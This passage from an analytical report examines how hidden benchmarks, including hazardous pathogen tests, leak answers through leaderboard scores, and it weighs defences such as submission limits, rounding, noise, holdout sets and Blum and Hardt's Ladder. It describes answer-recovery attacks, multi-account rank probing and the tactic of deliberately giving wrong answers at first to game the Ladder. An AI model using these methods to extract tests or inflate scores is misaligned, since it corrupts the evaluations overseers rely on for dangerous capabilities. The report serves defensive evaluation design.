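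SecureBio's testing of two GPT-5.5 versions would yield only two total scores per test, too few for either calculation. An automated service that gave a developer 50 scores a day would provide enough for the 12-score calculation on the first day and enough for the 387-score calculation on the eighth.

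## How can a host limit what its scores reveal, and at what cost?

Giving out scores can harm a hidden test in two ways. Someone can use the scores to recover the answers, as Whitehill did on Kaggle, or a developer can use them to pick a model that scored well on these particular items by chance. The second is a common form of adaptive overfitting. It doesn't require an attacker, and it makes the score less reliable even though the answers stay secret.

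### How much overfitting happens in ordinary use

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) noted that Kaggle contestants frequently did worse on a final, unused test set than on the one that had given them feedback. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a later study of about a hundred Kaggle contests that found little overfitting of this kind. When researchers collected new versions of two popular image tests, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes these drops largely to differences between the new and old images, and reports that the models ranked in much the same order on both.

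Fregonara and colleagues also directly measured the advantage of choosing models by their test scores. They trained 36,000 models in groups of 30, varying settings such as how fast a model learns. From each group they picked the model that did best on the test set and the one that did best on a separate validation set, and compared the two models' test scores. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same model almost half the time. For 20 of the 24 combinations of model type and test in their main results, the average advantage from choosing on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed if every developer chose on the test set, but a developer who did so alone gained an unfair advantage.

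Relative to that variation, the advantage was largest on a language test with only 4,076 examples split between training, validation and testing. A hazardous test with a few hundred items is even smaller, so its host can be only partly reassured by these results.

One hosted evaluation provides some further reassurance that repeated submissions need not lead teams to overfit to a hidden test set. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US research programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models. Teams could submit repeatedly to a hidden test set, and the organisers kept a separate holdout. In the examples the report discusses, teams often did better on the training data than on either hidden set, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout.

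The ARC puzzles had no such second set for most of their history. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles across four contests. This is a rough estimate, since the 2024 contest alone drew 17,789 entries. The paper doesn't show that the repeated scoring raised anyone's result.

### Picking the best of many scores

The clearest recent case of selection is Meta's use of the voting site Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted Meta's 27 private versions and found that the site let some companies test many versions and publish only the best score. To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error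 of about 20 points, so the difference was well within chance, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places for nothing. (Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose that they have entered models themselves.)

Luck can also inflate the best score when a developer submits many versions of a model to a hidden test. Suppose a developer submits 27 versions, each with a true score of 52%, to a test of 322 items. If luck affected each version independently, the best score would on average be about 5.6 points too high. But versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, which reduces this error. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found a correlation of 0.94 between related models' answers on a general knowledge test and 0.40 on a mathematics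 test. The average error would be about 1.4 points with the first correlation and 4.3 points with the second.

Choosing one version out of 27 uses at most 4.8 bits of information about the test, far too little to recover its contents. Hiding information is therefore a poor remedy for selection, and telling readers how many versions the developer tried works better. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

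Yang and Chen show why the number of versions a developer tries matters. They checked 394 claims on another leaderboard that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, and 391 lacked statistical support even if each developer had tried only one version. One of the remaining three would lose its support if the developer had tried three versions. Yang and Chen couldn't see how many versions a developer had tried, so they calculated how many the developer could have tried without each claim losing its support. A host knows how many versions it has scored and can publish that number without revealing anything about the test items.

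### Fewer scores

A submission limit is the most dependable defence against recovery because it works whatever the attacker does. For example, three exact scores on a 322-item test reveal at most 25 bits of information.

Strict submission limits hurt honest developers, who may waste a submission on a formatting error. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, object that such limits also stop contestants from refining their models. That is a loss in a medical contest, but the host of a test on how to grow pathogens has good reason not to help submitters improve their models.

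### Coarser scores

Rounding saves less than one might expect, as the table shows for a test of 322 items.

| What the host reports | Possible values | Most one score can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number correct | 323 | 8.3 bits |
| Whole percentage | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Nearest 5 points | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Nearest 10 points | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |

Rounding scores to whole percentages loses little useful information, because a score near 50% on a 322-item test already has a standard error of about 2.8 points. But it barely hinders an attacker. Blum and Hardt's analysis of their random-answer attack implies that rounding offers no reliable protection unless the steps are wider than about 1/√n, where n is the number of items, which is 5.6 points for this test.

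Reporting only pass or fail reveals much less per submission than reporting a score, but it can hide large changes in ability. If the pass mark is 50%, a model that climbs from 20% to 49% appears not to have changed, and people monitoring dangerous abilities would want to know about that climb. Pass-or-fail reporting also isn't safe without a submission limit, since 1,000 verdicts can reveal 1,000 bits of information.

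SecureBio's rule of reporting only overall figures prevents far more leakage than rounding does, because right-or-wrong results for every item could reveal 322 bits at once. Scores for each subject are a compromise between overall figures and item results, but *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that these scores can do more damage than their small number suggests.

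Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model tests with programs that sent each question to one of two models at random. They combined the programs that got favourable feedback by majority vote, then checked the result on held-out questions. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the combined program won falsely in 49% of trials on average, taking first place on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. When the leaderboard showed scores by task for any program that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, false wins rose to 95%, because there were now many ways to set a record.

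These attacks took 2,048 submissions on one test and 32,768 on each of the others, and Allouah and Duchi don't establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. A host that accepts three submissions can probably publish scores by subject without revealing too much, but one that accepts thousands can't.

### Adding noise

A host can also add a random number to each score, so that small differences between submissions no longer mean much. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) simulated an attack with random answer sheets. The attack mostly failed when the noise was about three times as large as the natural variation in the sheets' scores.

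If each answer were a yes or no, noise of that size would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images. On 322 items, the standard deviation would be about 8.4 points. A host could then easily report a true score of 52% as 40% or 65%, which would make the test nearly useless for comparing models.

A submitter can also reduce the noise by submitting the same model repeatedly and averaging the scores. Averaging 16 submissions cuts the noise to a quarter. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest rejecting submissions that are duplicates or very closely correlated. But a submitter can change one weight to get a formally different model that gives the same answers, and a strict correlation rule would also reject legitimate new versions of a model.

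The reusable holdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), uses noise more sparingly. The host scores each submission on both the submitter's practice set and the hidden set. If the two scores are within a threshold of each other, the host returns only the practice score. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The host also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering once the budget runs out.

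MLCommons could try this with AILuminate, because its practice and official prompts come from the same pool. The owner of a pathogen test would first have to give submitters a practice set of similar questions, which is what hosting is meant to avoid. Feldman and colleagues note that most benchmarks and contests still use an ordinary holdout, even when the test is harmless.

### Keeping some items back

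If a host gives feedback on only part of a test, the scores can't reveal the answers to the rest. In one Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt studied, the running leaderboard used 3,600 photographs and the final ranking used another 8,400. Splitting a test this way makes each score less precise, which is a serious loss when the test has only 322 items. If the host uses 100 items for feedback and keeps 222 for a final score, the standard error for scores near 50% is 5 percentage points for the feedback and 3.4 for the final score, compared with 2.8 for the whole test.

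The host should use the same 100 items in every test. If it drew a new 100 each time, only about eight of the 322 items would remain unused after ten tests, and a developer running the model on its own servers would have nearly the whole test in its logs.

For the 2025 contest on the second version of the ARC test, Chollet and colleagues used the semi-private puzzles for running scores and kept the private ones for final scoring. They had said in their 2024 report that separate sets would eliminate the risk of overfitting to the private puzzles. That holds for one contest, but if the organisers reuse the final set the next year, entrants will also have the 2025 final scores as feedback.

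### Checking who is submitting

A limit of three scores per submitter doesn't work if one person can open 100 accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) shows that, for yes-or-no questions, an attacker with two accounts can exploit even a leaderboard that shows only exact ranks. The attacker submits an answer sheet from each account, with the two sheets differing in a single answer, and the sheet that ranks higher has that answer right. By repeating this for each question, the attacker can eventually reach a perfect score.

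Real contests have this problem too. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* quotes the organisers of ToothFairy2, a dental scan contest that counted only each team's latest entry. They found several accounts, apparently linked to the same group, with identical scores on many separate measures, and removed the duplicates. The accounts were easy to catch because their submissions were the same, but a more careful group would have changed a few answers. A host therefore needs to verify identities before the test as well as check for suspicious results afterwards.

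### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder combines rounding with a rule for when to give feedback. It has one setting, a step size η. Blum and Hardt count errors, so lower scores are better, but the procedure works the same way with the share of correct answers.

1. Start with a displayed score below any possible real score.
2. Receive a submission and mark it on the hidden items.
3. If its score beats the displayed score by more than η, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
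4. Otherwise, leave the displayed score as it is.
5. Show the displayed score to the submitter and wait for the next submission.

Here is how five versions of a model would fare with η = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

| Version | Real score | Score it has to beat | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | None | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 3 | 57% | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 59% | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 48% | 60% | 55% |

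The developer can't tell whether version 5 was slightly better than version 3 or much worse. Most submissions therefore reveal very little, and only a limited number can change the displayed score, because each must raise it by a full step. Blum and Hardt show that k submissions with a step of η reveal at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits. For 1,000 submissions and a step of 0.05, this is 22 × log₂(80,000), or about 358 bits. By comparison, 1,000 exact scores on a 322-item test could reveal about 8,300 bits.

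The Ladder reveals even less about a strong model, because there is less room for improvement. Suppose a developer's model starts with 250 of the 322 answers right, and the developer needs another 72 bits to determine the rest. The displayed score starts at 80% and can change at most three more times, so another 999 submissions would yield only about 28 bits. But a developer could give wrong answers on purpose at first, then use the answers it already knows to raise later scores past each step. Hardt's attack on the Ladder uses a reserve of easy questions in much this way.

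### Why the Ladder's guarantee fails on small tests

The Ladder also comes with a guarantee about accuracy. Call a model's *true score* the one it would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. The displayed score should be close to the best true score among the submissions so far. With n hidden items, the probability that the two differ by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4k/η) + 1).

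With a well-chosen step, the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can produce an error that grows with √(k/n). The Ladder's main theoretical advantage is therefore that its error depends much less on the number of submissions.

However, the guarantee is not useful for a test of 322 items. With a step of 0.05 and 1,000 submissions, the formula gives a probability below 1 only when ε is greater than about 0.62, even if the logarithm is natural, the more favourable reading. Once the step is added, the formula can rule out only errors of more than 67 percentage points. If the displayed score is 50%, the true score can't be more than 50 points away in any case. A test would need about 50,000 items for the formula to guarantee an error of at most 10 points with 95% probability.

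The formula covers the worst possible attacker, so the Ladder's actual error may be smaller than 67 points. The limit of 358 bits still holds because it doesn't depend on the number of items. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size to 1,785 real Kaggle submissions, only a few of the top ten places changed. But that leaderboard used 3,600 photographs, and the contest had already shown little overfitting.

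The guarantee weakens further when one person controls several accounts. Zheng's version of the theorem requires the number of items to grow in proportion to the number of those accounts. Someone who opens a new account for each submission gets a fresh score every time, so the Ladder then works just like an ordinary leaderboard.

### Attacks on the Ladder, and two repairs

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that small tests are also vulnerable in practice. They simulated 120 cases, each with 1,000 measurements that had no real connection to the outcome, and split them into three roughly equal sets, so the leaderboard used only about 40 cases.

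The attacker submits one simple model per measurement and notes which submission last improved the displayed score. The measurement in that submission must fit the hidden outcomes by luck. The attacker keeps it, tries adding each of the others in turn, and repeats. After ten rounds, the error on the leaderboard fell to around 0.4, although a model with no predictive power should score about 1. The attack takes nearly 10,000 submissions, so even a generous limit on submissions would stop it.

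One remedy, LadderBoot, adds noise to the displayed score. The host draws several random samples of the hidden cases, in which some cases repeat and others are left out, then scores the submission on each sample and reports the average. Averaging ten samples left enough noise to hide which submission had caused the last improvement, but averaging 100 or 1,000 did not. LadderBoot still needs a submission limit, because an attacker can average away this noise too.

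Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds noise both to the comparison in step 3 and to any new score it displays. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4, compared with 1/n^(1/3) for the original. This theoretical guarantee is better, but still too weak to be useful for a test with a few hundred items.

The Ladder has a more basic drawback for tests of dangerous abilities, because it displays the best score so far, while a safety assessment requires the score of the model being assessed. If a researcher removes dangerous knowledge from a model and its score falls, the Ladder will show no change. A host could use the Ladder for a developer's private feedback and still publish the released model's real score, but the host should count that score against the limit because it is also feedback.

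### A policy for a few submitters and one for many

All these defences make results coarser, less frequent or harder to check. Rounding hides small improvements, and reserving items for a final set leaves fewer for everything else. If the host adds noise, an outsider who repeats a test and gets a different score can't easily tell whether the noise or a mistake by the host explains the difference. How much of this loss a host should accept depends mainly on how many scores it gives out and whether it knows who receives them.

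| | A few vetted submitters | Open submission |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Contract with a known organisation | Verified before the first submission, with related accounts sharing one limit |
| Number of scores | Two or three per model | One every few months |
| Feedback | Number correct and number refused, but no logs or results by item | Overall score to the nearest 5 points, or a Ladder |
| Final set | Useful if the test is large enough | Essential, and replaced after use |
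| Published for readers | Score, margin of error and number of versions tested | The same, from the final set |

Under the vetted policy, the host can report informative scores. Three reports of the number correct and the number refused reveal at most 47 bits on a test of 322 items, and readers need the number refused to interpret the score. Adding noise or a Ladder mechanism would remove useful detail and add very little secrecy.

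Open submission needs the stricter rules because the information revealed by each score adds up. A score rounded to the nearest 5 points reveals at most 4.4 bits, but someone with 100 undetected accounts could collect up to 440 bits by getting one score from each. Detecting the accounts would help more than rounding scores more coarsely.

Even the strict policy would give a training signal to someone building a model to advise on pathogens. The Ladder filters out small, uncertain gains but reports large ones, which are the most useful to that person. Open submission can work for tests of coding or face recognition, but the host of a pathogen test should accept only submitters it has vetted.
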